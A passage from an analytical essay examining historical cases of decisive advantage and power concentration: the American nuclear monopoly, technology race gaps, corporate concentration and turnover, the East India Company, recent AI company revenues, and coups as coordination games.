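3. Only an international authority with sole control of atomic weapons could prevent this.
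4. The Soviet Union would accept such an authority only if the alternative was war.
5. If it refused even then, a war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be short enough to be worth fighting.

Russell concluded that the United States and its allies should threaten the Soviet Union with war while the American nuclear monopoly lasted. He wrote in October 1945 that if the Soviet Union refused to join a confederation after being given time to consider, war would be justified and a pretext would be easy to find. In a November 1947 letter to Albert Einstein, which Hayhurst quotes, he wrote that the only hope of peace lay in "frightening Russia", and that this hope was slender.

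Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, argues that it does not, because Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. But in a 1959 BBC interview quoted in The Spectator (1996), Russell was asked whether he had advocated preventive war against communism and replied that it was "entirely true". Blitz attributes such statements to confused recollection.

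Blitz's distinction fits Russell's public statements fairly well but fits a private letter of May 1948 badly. In the extracts in *Record Detail for 85852*, an entry in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, Russell doubts that the Russians will yield without war and says that war would be worthwhile despite the harm it would do. If he expected a threat of war to fail, advocating it was not much different from advocating war.

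Russell's first premise was correct. His second has not come true in more than seventy-five years, though the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close enough that luck may be part of the reason. His fifth was the weakest, since the Harmon committee did not expect a quick surrender. In October 1947, N.Z.P.A. reported, Russell warned an audience in Amsterdam that Soviet troops would occupy western Europe if war came after the Soviet Union had a store of atomic bombs. American planners thought Soviet troops could do so even without atomic bombs.

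The mathematician John von Neumann is often cited with Russell as an advocate of using the monopoly. In his best-known remark, he asked those who would bomb the Russians tomorrow why they should not do it today. But American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a notice of William Poundstone's book on von Neumann, dates the remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

### Why the United States did not attack

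The Soviet army gave Moscow a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons. Even if American bombers burned Soviet cities, Soviet troops could still advance as far as Paris. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Soviet Union also demobilised, but it still had nearly 3 million in 1948, many of them close to western Europe.

American planners also knew little about their targets. They relied heavily on aerial photographs that the Germans had taken during the war, which covered little of the Soviet Union beyond the Urals. They did not know where the main Soviet atomic plants were, so an attack meant to stop the Soviet bomb might have missed them. Preventing another attempt would have required inspectors or an army of occupation across the largest country in the world.

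Moral and political objections also mattered. In July 1948, President Harry Truman told advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. He refused to give the armed forces custody of it. In 1950, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a journalist that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

Many officials also believed they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, expected the Soviet Union to need fifteen to twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. The scientific administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had been much closer in 1944, when they said another country might catch up in three or four years.

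Secrecy made it harder for politicians to assess the American nuclear monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy. He complained that almost nobody outside the Atomic Energy Commission and the senior military knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

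The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. After the war many scientists left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the reactors that made plutonium ran at reduced power so that they would last longer. A government determined to exploit the monopoly would have expanded production from 1945. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage between 1945 and 1949, or have been in a position to achieve one. The Harmon report is strong evidence that it did not have such an advantage. The possibility that it could have achieved one is harder to rule out, because nobody can know what four years of all-out production would have yielded or how the Soviet Union would have reacted.

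The American advantage in usable weapons was greatest after the monopoly ended. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 and few bombers that could reach America and return. This is why some of the loudest calls for preventive war came in 1950. That year, Time's *Background For War* set out the argument that American superiority would probably never be greater and that a couple of hundred Soviet bombs would be enough to destroy the centres of American industry. Having more bombs than a rival helps little once both sides have enough to ruin each other.

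### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan, named after its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, an international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and all dangerous nuclear technology. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would lose their veto over punishments for breaking the agreement. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working.

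The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs first and the details of inspection would be settled later. Bostrom writes that Stalin rejected the American plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Stalin had another good reason, because if Soviet work stopped and the agreement then collapsed, the Americans would still know how to make a bomb and the Soviet Union would not. The Americans faced the same commitment problem, since they feared that secret Soviet work would continue if they disarmed first.

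The monopoly gave Baruch limited leverage. The United States had only about nine bombs when he presented the plan, and Stalin had already made a Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945. The United States also made no threat to use its bombs if the Soviet Union refused, so Russell's fourth premise, that a threat of war might succeed where an offer would not, was never directly tested.

### The Berlin blockade

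The Berlin blockade was a partial test of the American nuclear monopoly. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The monopoly did not deter Stalin from doing this, nor did it make the Americans confident enough to break through by land. The American commander in Germany, Lucius Clay, wanted to send an armed convoy, but Washington refused.

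Instead the United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost eleven months. In July 1948 the United States also moved about 60 B-29s to Britain. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, although newspapers called them atomic bombers.

Stalin did not order his forces to shoot down the transport planes, and he ended the Berlin blockade in May 1949 in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers. The bomb may have helped restrain him. But attacking the planes would have risked war with the United States, whose industry had just helped defeat Germany and Japan, so it is hard to say how much the bomb added.

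The monopoly had one clear benefit for the United States. It made the American promise to defend western Europe more credible when few American troops were there, and that promise became the basis of NATO in April 1949. It did not give the United States hegemony, because Washington could not direct the foreign policy of the other great power, the Soviet Union. Washington also could not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or in China in 1949.

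### How the Soviet Union caught up

Spies helped the Soviet Union a great deal. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who described the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The United States itself revealed useful information, most importantly by showing at Hiroshima that the bomb worked, but also in an official account of the Manhattan Project published in August 1945.

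Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without it, rather than four. Soviet physicists had been studying fission since before the war, and in 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and about twice as powerful as their copy of the American bomb.

Producing the plutonium was harder. At first the Soviet Union had very little uranium. It seized about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which probably saved another year, and opened mines in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, many of them prisoners. The first production reactor started in June 1948, and fourteen months later the project had enough plutonium for a test.

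Britain's experience also suggests that knowledge did not determine how quickly a country could build a bomb. Shulman (2011) points out that Britain had formally taken part in the Manhattan Project. Its scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos, yet it tested its first bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. American law cut off most cooperation from 1946, and Britain put far fewer people and resources into its programme than Stalin put into his.

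### Dreadnoughts, hydrogen bombs and other races

Leads in other weapons were often shorter. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It made existing battleships look obsolete because it was faster and had ten heavy guns, while they usually had four. Germany had its first comparable ship in October 1909, less than three years later. The American and Japanese navies were already working on similar ideas before Dreadnought was finished.

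One ship could not control the sea, and the new design also reduced the value of Britain's large fleet of older battleships. Britain stayed ahead by building more of the new type. In 1914 it had about 29 dreadnoughts, counting battlecruisers, and Germany had about 17. Britain's greater number of shipyards and its willingness to pay for the ships mattered much more than having built the first one.

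The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which milestone is counted. The United States set off the first large thermonuclear explosion in November 1952, with a device that weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that an aircraft could carry, but it got only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans, and dropped it from an aircraft. The United States did not test a hydrogen bomb that way until 1956, although by then it already had deliverable ones in stock.

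Bostrom compares six technology races between the superpowers to gauge how large a lead might be. He uses the result to argue that the first AI project to improve very quickly could finish before its nearest rival had started.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
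| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The average gap is about 26 months and the median is 20. Bostrom also gives examples of much longer leads. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after the Chinese. He thinks gaps have narrowed because knowledge now spreads faster.

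The table probably understates the typical gap, because all six races were between two rich rivals trying hard to match each other. The third country to build a fission bomb did so seven years after the first, the fourth fifteen years after and the fifth nineteen.

Judging who leads by who first had a weapon can also be misleading. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before an American one flew its full range. The prospect of a "missile gap" greatly alarmed the United States, but by 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles ready to fire, while the United States had dozens.

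Some leads bring little advantage because their holders do little with them. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. They kept the ideas secret and made little use of them, and academic researchers found the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978.

### How often technologies jump

The atomic bomb was a sudden jump from earlier explosives. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined how common such jumps are. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in 5, so the new record came 95 years early.

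Researchers examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly jumped at least a century ahead of a trend, and twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained such a jump. The researchers treat this share as an upper limit because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. According to a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, they also dropped weaker candidates before counting, so 32 per cent is much too high for technologies in general.

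Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump: fission was a newly discovered source of energy, by the time scientists understood its potential it was already worth a huge effort, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material.

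But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, though the evidence was weak. This fits the small stockpile of the late 1940s, since each bomb was extremely powerful but expensive and slow to make.

Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of fifteen trends whose growth rate changed sharply, fourteen had a jump when the rate changed. Nuclear weapons developed similarly. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one it had dropped on Hiroshima. By then the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, so both countries gained from the faster progress.

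Three of the ten events were new weapons, and none of them made its owner dominant. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. The Soviet intercontinental missile was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic, but the United States soon had more of these missiles. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air; the previous record the researchers knew of was about one mile. But its shells were small, it was only accurate enough to hit a city, and Germany lost the war that year.

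## Firms: rising concentration and falling leaders

Concentration can rise for decades without any one company keeping its lead. Over the past century, the largest companies as a group have taken a growing share of the economy in most rich countries with good records. But an individual company can lose its lead within a few years. Nokia made about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 and about 3 per cent in 2013.

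### A century of American tax records

The best long record of corporate concentration comes from the United States. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised statistics that the American tax authority has published since 1918. The largest 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018. The share owned by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent over the same period. The top 1 per cent's share of sales also rose, from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

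The tax statistics sort corporations into size classes without naming them, so Kwon and colleagues had to estimate how much the top 1 per cent owned. For the lower limit of each class, they divided the average assets of all companies above the limit by the limit itself. They then fitted a smooth curve through these ratios and read off its value at the 1 per cent mark. If the smallest company in the top 1 per cent has $10 million in assets and the ratio there is 7, the top 1 per cent averages $70 million. If the average for all corporations is $1 million, the top 1 per cent owns 0.01 × 70, or 70 per cent, of all corporate assets. Adding up the size classes gives almost identical results.

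The table shows the top 1 per cent's share of assets, averaged by decade. Concentration rose earlier in manufacturing than in services and trade.

| Share of assets (per cent) | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72 | 74 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
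| Agriculture | 33 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 47 |

The 97 per cent share is divided among the thousands of companies in the top 1 per cent, so it does not imply a near-monopoly. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. Tracking a fixed number of companies is a better way to tell whether power is concentrating in a few of them. The 100 largest manufacturers owned around 20 per cent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 per cent by the 1970s. But Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies in the whole economy tend to find weaker trends.

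The most likely cause is economies of scale, which make each unit cheaper as a company produces more. If a program costs $100 million to write and $1 a copy to deliver, a company that sells a million copies spends $101 on each, while one that sells 100 million spends $2. In an article for ProMarket, Kwon and colleagues report that concentration rose most in the industries and periods where spending on research and information technology rose most. They found no significant link between concentration and the number of antitrust cases the government brought or the budget for bringing them. Antitrust may still be useful, because a case usually concerns one product and can change that market without altering figures for the whole economy.

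### More sales without more workers

The trend also appears outside the United States. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, collected similar records for ten other rich market economies. In the countries with sales data, the top 1 per cent of firms typically made about half of all sales in the 1950s and about 80 per cent by the 2010s. Top firms' shares of income and capital also rose. But the 1 per cent of firms with the most employees had roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century.

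Ma and colleagues suggest that automation explains the difference. Machines have become cheaper relative to labour, and large firms are more likely to find the upfront cost of automating worthwhile, so they can expand without hiring in proportion. Retail and wholesale trade fits this explanation, because automation has been harder there and the largest firms' share of employment has risen almost as much as their share of sales. The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. If the explanation is right, a company's headcount is a poor guide to its economic weight, and more capable machines could make it less reliable.

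Both studies warn that concentration is not the same as market power, the ability to keep prices well above costs. Ma and colleagues give the example of a fairly small rental company with a near-monopoly in one Chicago neighbourhood, which probably has more market power than most Walmart stores. National concentration can even rise while competition increases. Suppose five towns each have one grocer, and two national chains replace them, competing in every town. Each leading company's national share rises from 20 to 50 per cent, but shoppers in each town now have two shops instead of one.

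No single company is close to dominating the American economy. The 1,000 largest take about half of all company revenue, an average of 0.05 per cent each.

### How long the largest firms stay on top

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) compares the 388 largest American manufacturing and mining companies of 1955 with those of 2018. Only 21 per cent of the 1955 companies were still on the list in 2018. Another 21 per cent had become part of companies on the list, and foreign firms had bought 22 per cent. If the risk of dropping off the list was constant, the first figure implies that about 2.4 per cent of the remaining companies did so each year. Turnover was higher in retail and wholesale trade, where only nine of the 50 largest companies remained.

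Many of the companies new to the list had been founded decades earlier. In each of 1917, 1955 and 2018, most of the largest manufacturers had been founded between 1880 and 1920, so their median age rose from 30 to 57 and then to 98. But of the 137 companies from that period on the 2018 list, only 50 had been on the 1955 list. *Superstar Firms* argues that new companies around 1900 could build themselves around mass production, while older ones were too rigid to adopt it. The new companies then improved with practice, which made it hard for later entrants to displace them. A change in technology may therefore favour a generation of firms for a century, but we can't predict from it which of them will lead.

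Turnover figures alone can't show whether leaders have a lasting advantage, because luck can also keep a company in first place for a long time. In *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (2004), the economist John Sutton tested for such an advantage using yearly market shares from 1974 to 1999 in 45 Japanese industries, from beer to photocopiers. He compared them with a random walk, in which a company's next gain or loss does not depend on whether it is ahead.

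Sutton found that the typical yearly change in a company's market share grows with the square root of the share. The square roots of all companies' shares therefore fluctuate by about the same amount, which makes the random walk easy to calculate. If the leader has 36 per cent of the market and its rival has 25 per cent, the square roots are 6 and 5. If each root typically moves by 0.2 a year, the leader's share moves by about 2.4 points, and the gap between the roots has a standard deviation of 0.28 × √t after t years. The chance that the rival has overtaken the leader at some point is about 36 per cent after 15 years and reaches 50 per cent only after about 27, so a leader with no special advantage can easily last a generation.

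In Sutton's data, the second-largest company overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 of the 45 industries. The random walk predicted 14.7, with a 95 per cent range of 9.4 to 18.9. In some of his other tests, leaders more clearly lasted longer than would be expected by chance, but the overall effect was modest. He also found very different patterns in industries that looked alike. Leadership in cash registers changed repeatedly as the technology changed, while margarine makers copied each other's new products so quickly that their market shares barely moved.

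Leaders may have become more secure since then. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) find in *Declining Industrial Disruption* that since 2000, American companies among the top four in their industry have become more likely to stay there for the next four years. They attribute most of the change to large firms' spending on software for their own use, such as Walmart's inventory systems. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, an OECD working paper, defines markets more narrowly and finds that leaders' positions are about as open to challenge as before, with some signs that they have become less open.

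### Nokia, IBM and Microsoft

Three famous companies lost most or part of their lead over very different lengths of time.

| Company | Market | Peak share | Later share | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | American oil refining | about 90% (1880) | about 64% (1911) | 31 |
| IBM | Personal computers of IBM's design | nearly 100% (1982) | about 10% (1994) | 12 |
| Nokia | Smartphones | about 50% (2007) | about 3% (2013) | 6 |

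Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and sold fewer than 4 million that year, while Nokia sold 437 million phones of all kinds. Nokia's smartphones used Symbian, an operating system designed for keypads and very little memory. To replace it, Nokia would have had to start again with new software while its old phones were still very profitable. Nokia sold more phones in 2010 than in 2007, so its total sales showed little sign of trouble. But by mid-2011 Apple and Samsung were each selling more smartphones than Nokia, and in 2014 Nokia sold its phone business to Microsoft.

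Concentration in smartphone operating systems rose as Symbian lost its lead. Symbian ran about 64 per cent of new smartphones in 2007, when the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration was about 0.44. By 2015 Symbian was gone, and Google's Android had about 82 per cent and Apple's iOS about 16 per cent, which gives an index of 0.70. Phone makers were less concentrated, because Google let many of them use Android.

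Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, explain much of the concentration. Developers write applications for the most popular systems, and customers choose the systems with the most applications. This favours whoever gets ahead early, so it can protect a leader but also speed up its fall once a rival pulls ahead.

IBM set the standard for personal computers but lost control of it. IBM made most of the world's large computers when it released its personal computer in 1981. To finish the machine quickly, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the system to others. IBM's revenue that year was $29 billion and Microsoft's was $16 million. Compaq and other companies soon made machines that ran the same programs, and Compaq passed IBM as the largest seller of personal computers in 1994. Microsoft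 supplied the operating system for nearly all of them, and through the 1990s it had more than 90 per cent of the market for personal computer operating systems.

The date when Microsoft overtook IBM depends on the measure. Investors briefly valued Microsoft above IBM in January 1993, when IBM's revenue was still about 17 times Microsoft's. Microsoft's revenue did not pass IBM's until 2015.

Microsoft's position lasted much longer, but only on personal computers. Its network effects there gave it very little protection in the new smartphone market. Few developers wrote applications for its phones, and its share of smartphones stayed in the low single digits. Buying Nokia's phone business did not help, and in 2015 Microsoft wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase, more than it had paid.

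### Standard Oil and antitrust

Standard Oil rose faster than Nokia or IBM fell. John D. Rockefeller founded it in 1870 with about 4 per cent of American refining, and ten years later it had about 90 per cent. In early 1872 it bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland within a few weeks. Its size let it demand secret discounts from railways, which made it hard for smaller refiners to compete. It also gained economies of scale by concentrating production in a few very large refineries, which cut the cost of refining a gallon of oil from about 1.5 cents in the early 1880s to about half a cent in 1885.

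The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. By then its share of refining had fallen to about 64 per cent. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had given rivals such as Gulf and Texaco their own supplies, and Standard had been slow to move into some of these regions. Competition had weakened the monopoly before the court acted, but this took three decades and still left Standard with most of the market.

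The break-up split Standard into 34 companies of very unequal size. If they had been equal, Standard's contribution to the concentration index would have fallen from 0.41 to 0.012, but the actual fall was smaller. Rockefeller and the other shareholders received stock in each successor, so the same people still owned the industry. Two of the largest successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

Antitrust cases can also end without a break-up. The US government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. A judge ordered Microsoft to split in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order the next year. These cases took years, so antitrust would be a weak safeguard against a company that could gain dominance within months. Still, a company's competitors can ask a government to break it up, whereas a state threatened by a rising great power has no higher authority to turn to.

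### The East India Company

The East India Company is a hard case because it acquired its own army and territory. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For its first century and a half, it was mainly a trading business with a few fortified ports. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its officers, led about 3,000 of its soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, who had around 50,000. Much of the Bengali army did not fight because Clive had made a secret deal with one of its commanders, Mir Jafar. Rich local bankers had also turned against the ruler.

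After another victory in 1764, the Company made the Mughal emperor grant it the right to collect taxes from about 20 million people in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. In Michael Mann's terms, it had turned economic power into military power and then into political power. Taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax, as in Qin's expansion. By the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 soldiers. In 1818, 61 years after Clive's first victory, it defeated the Marathas, its last major rivals in central India, and became the dominant power on the subcontinent.

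The British state took control of the Company in stages:

- In 1773, with the Company close to bankruptcy after a famine in Bengal and costly wars, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate its government of India.
- In 1784 Parliament created a board of ministers who could overrule the directors on political and military matters.
- In 1813 Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 its monopoly on trade with China. The Company then gave up trading altogether.
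- In 1858, after a large part of its Indian army had rebelled, the Crown took over its territory and troops.

The Company had considerable influence in London. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, and in 1783 its lobbying helped defeat a stricter bill. But it never used its army against the British government, and it is hard to see how it could have. The army was months away by sea. The directors and most shareholders lived in Britain, the navy protected the Company's ships, and its charter would lapse unless Parliament renewed it. Its British officers would also have had to fight their own country.

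Bengal's rulers had no such hold over the Company. They had treated it as a group of merchants who needed their permission to trade, and recognised too late that it had become a military rival. The case shows that a company can conquer a foreign state. It is poor evidence that a company can overpower the government it depends on, though that government took 85 years to gain full control of the Company.

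### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, have grown much faster than any of these firms did at a comparable size. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reached a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

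The overtaking formula for steady growth shows how unusual this was. The two companies' combined run rate was an estimated $30 billion at the start of 2026 (You and Bye), of which about $21 billion was OpenAI's. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's run rate grew roughly sevenfold, while OpenAI's nearly doubled. At those rates, Anthropic would have caught up in about four and a half months, around the middle of May. With a growth rate only five percentage points a year higher than OpenAI's, it would have taken 17 years.

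Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but concentration changed little. OpenAI had about 70 per cent of the two companies' combined run rate at the start of the year, and Anthropic had about 62 per cent by August. These shares exclude Google and the many other companies in the AI market.

Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October, up about a quarter in three months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had more than tripled in the first three months of the year. In its filing, the company warned of a possible sharp slowdown (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Run rates also make a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was reportedly $33.2 billion (Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). About $17 billion of this came in the third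 quarter. The company also returned to an operating loss that quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion a year is still less than 0.1 per cent of world output and about an eighth of Walmart's sales. Anthropic also depends heavily on other companies, and has committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, or about 11 times its annual run rate. Some of its computing suppliers also compete with it, so they could gain from its growth or try to limit it.

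## Seizing a state from within

The East India Company took 61 years to become the dominant power in India. In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, took over Niger, a country of about 26 million people, in two days. His men detained the elected president, and the next day the army command backed him, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the country's forces.

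Taking over an existing state can be the quickest way for a group to gain great power, because it gets an army, a treasury and an administration that it did not have to build. Most soldiers, tax collectors and clerks keep doing their jobs under the new leaders. But the group gains only what the state already has. Tchiani became the most powerful person in Niger, but Niger remained one of the poorest countries in the world. A takeover could bring a group close to dominating other states only if it happened in a great power.

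### Coups, self-coups and gradual takeovers

In a coup, soldiers or officials illegally remove the leader. In a self-coup, a sitting leader illegally seizes powers that belong to other institutions, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's support. In a gradual takeover, an elected government weakens courts, media and election authorities over several years, often through laws that each look valid on their own.

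Hugo Chávez of Venezuela tried two of these methods. In 1992, as an army officer, he led a coup attempt that failed within a day. He won the 1998 presidential election, then gradually weakened the checks on his power and stayed in office until he died in 2013.

### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

Usually only a few soldiers know about a coup in advance. The rest have to choose a side within hours, and choosing the losing side can mean prison or death. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), therefore argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to be on the same side as the others and has to guess which side they will choose. He rejects the older views that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

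According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh bases his model on a standard game in which two players prefer different outcomes but care most about ending up on the same side. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which commander A favours the coup and commander B favours the government. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
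|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the commanders choose different sides, their units fight each other and both get nothing. Let p be the probability each commander gives to the other backing the coup. A, who favours the coup, does better by backing it if 3p > 2(1 − p), which means p is above 40 per cent. B, who opposes it, does better by backing it if 2p > 3(1 − p), which means p is above 60 per cent. Their political views therefore affect their choices only when p is between 40 and 60 per cent. If each is 70 per cent sure that the other will back the coup, even B will back it.

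This explains why most coups involve little bloodshed and why plotters try to seize broadcasting stations early. Singh thinks they should use the stations to announce that they have already won, because the announcement comes true if enough officers believe it. In the interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Democracy Paradox, 2022), he describes officers who preferred one side but joined the other when it started to win, because they feared a civil war.

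Singh spent about 300 hours interviewing participants in coup attempts in Ghana and analysed 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking or junior officers, because generals can more easily convince others that the outcome is settled. He writes that he found no evidence that public opposition deters plotters, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016).

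The Soviet coup of August 1991 is hard to reconcile with the view that coups are battles. The plotters had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence that their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the Russian parliament building.

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts much of this theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power in July 1944, both sides assumed that most soldiers would stay loyal to him while he was alive. Once it was clear he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim wide support, and the coup collapsed. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a major television station,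 as Singh would have recommended, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks.

The model can accommodate part of Orbach's criticism. If B valued the government's survival at 9 and a successful coup at only 1, B would back the coup only if B were more than 90 per cent sure that A would too. Ideology also affects these expectations, because officers who know that their colleagues are devoted to the leader will expect them to resist. Singh's conclusion that expectations matter more than political views applies best where most officers do not care much who governs.

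### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, and they excluded self-coups.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Successful (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5 |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3 |
| Middle East | 72 | 45.8 |
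| Asia | 59 | 55.9 |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3 |

Coup attempts became less common after the 1960s. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and 12 in 1966, but only 12 from 2003 to 2010. The online textbook *Coups and regimes* uses a later version of the dataset with 491 attempts, about half of them successful. That is an average of about four attempts a year for every 100 countries since 1950. Success rates vary widely between countries. Haiti and Venezuela each had 13 attempts, but nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela.

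Most recent coups have been in Africa. allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem* counts ten successful coups in eight African countries between 2020 and October 2025. Soldiers also took power in Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, but an attempt in Benin failed after Nigeria's air force and regional troops intervened, according to ADF Magazine.

On 29 August 2026 some of Niger's soldiers tried to overthrow Tchiani. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that they apparently included junior officers and frontline troops, who had suffered heavy losses in a war against jihadists. Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) reports that state television went off the air for only about an hour, and that the presidential guard stayed loyal and retook an air base with Russian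 help. The failure fits Singh's finding about rank.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but a group of plotters has a lower chance than that because many plots never get as far as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Counting undiscovered plots would lower the rate further, although governments also invent plots as an excuse to arrest opponents.

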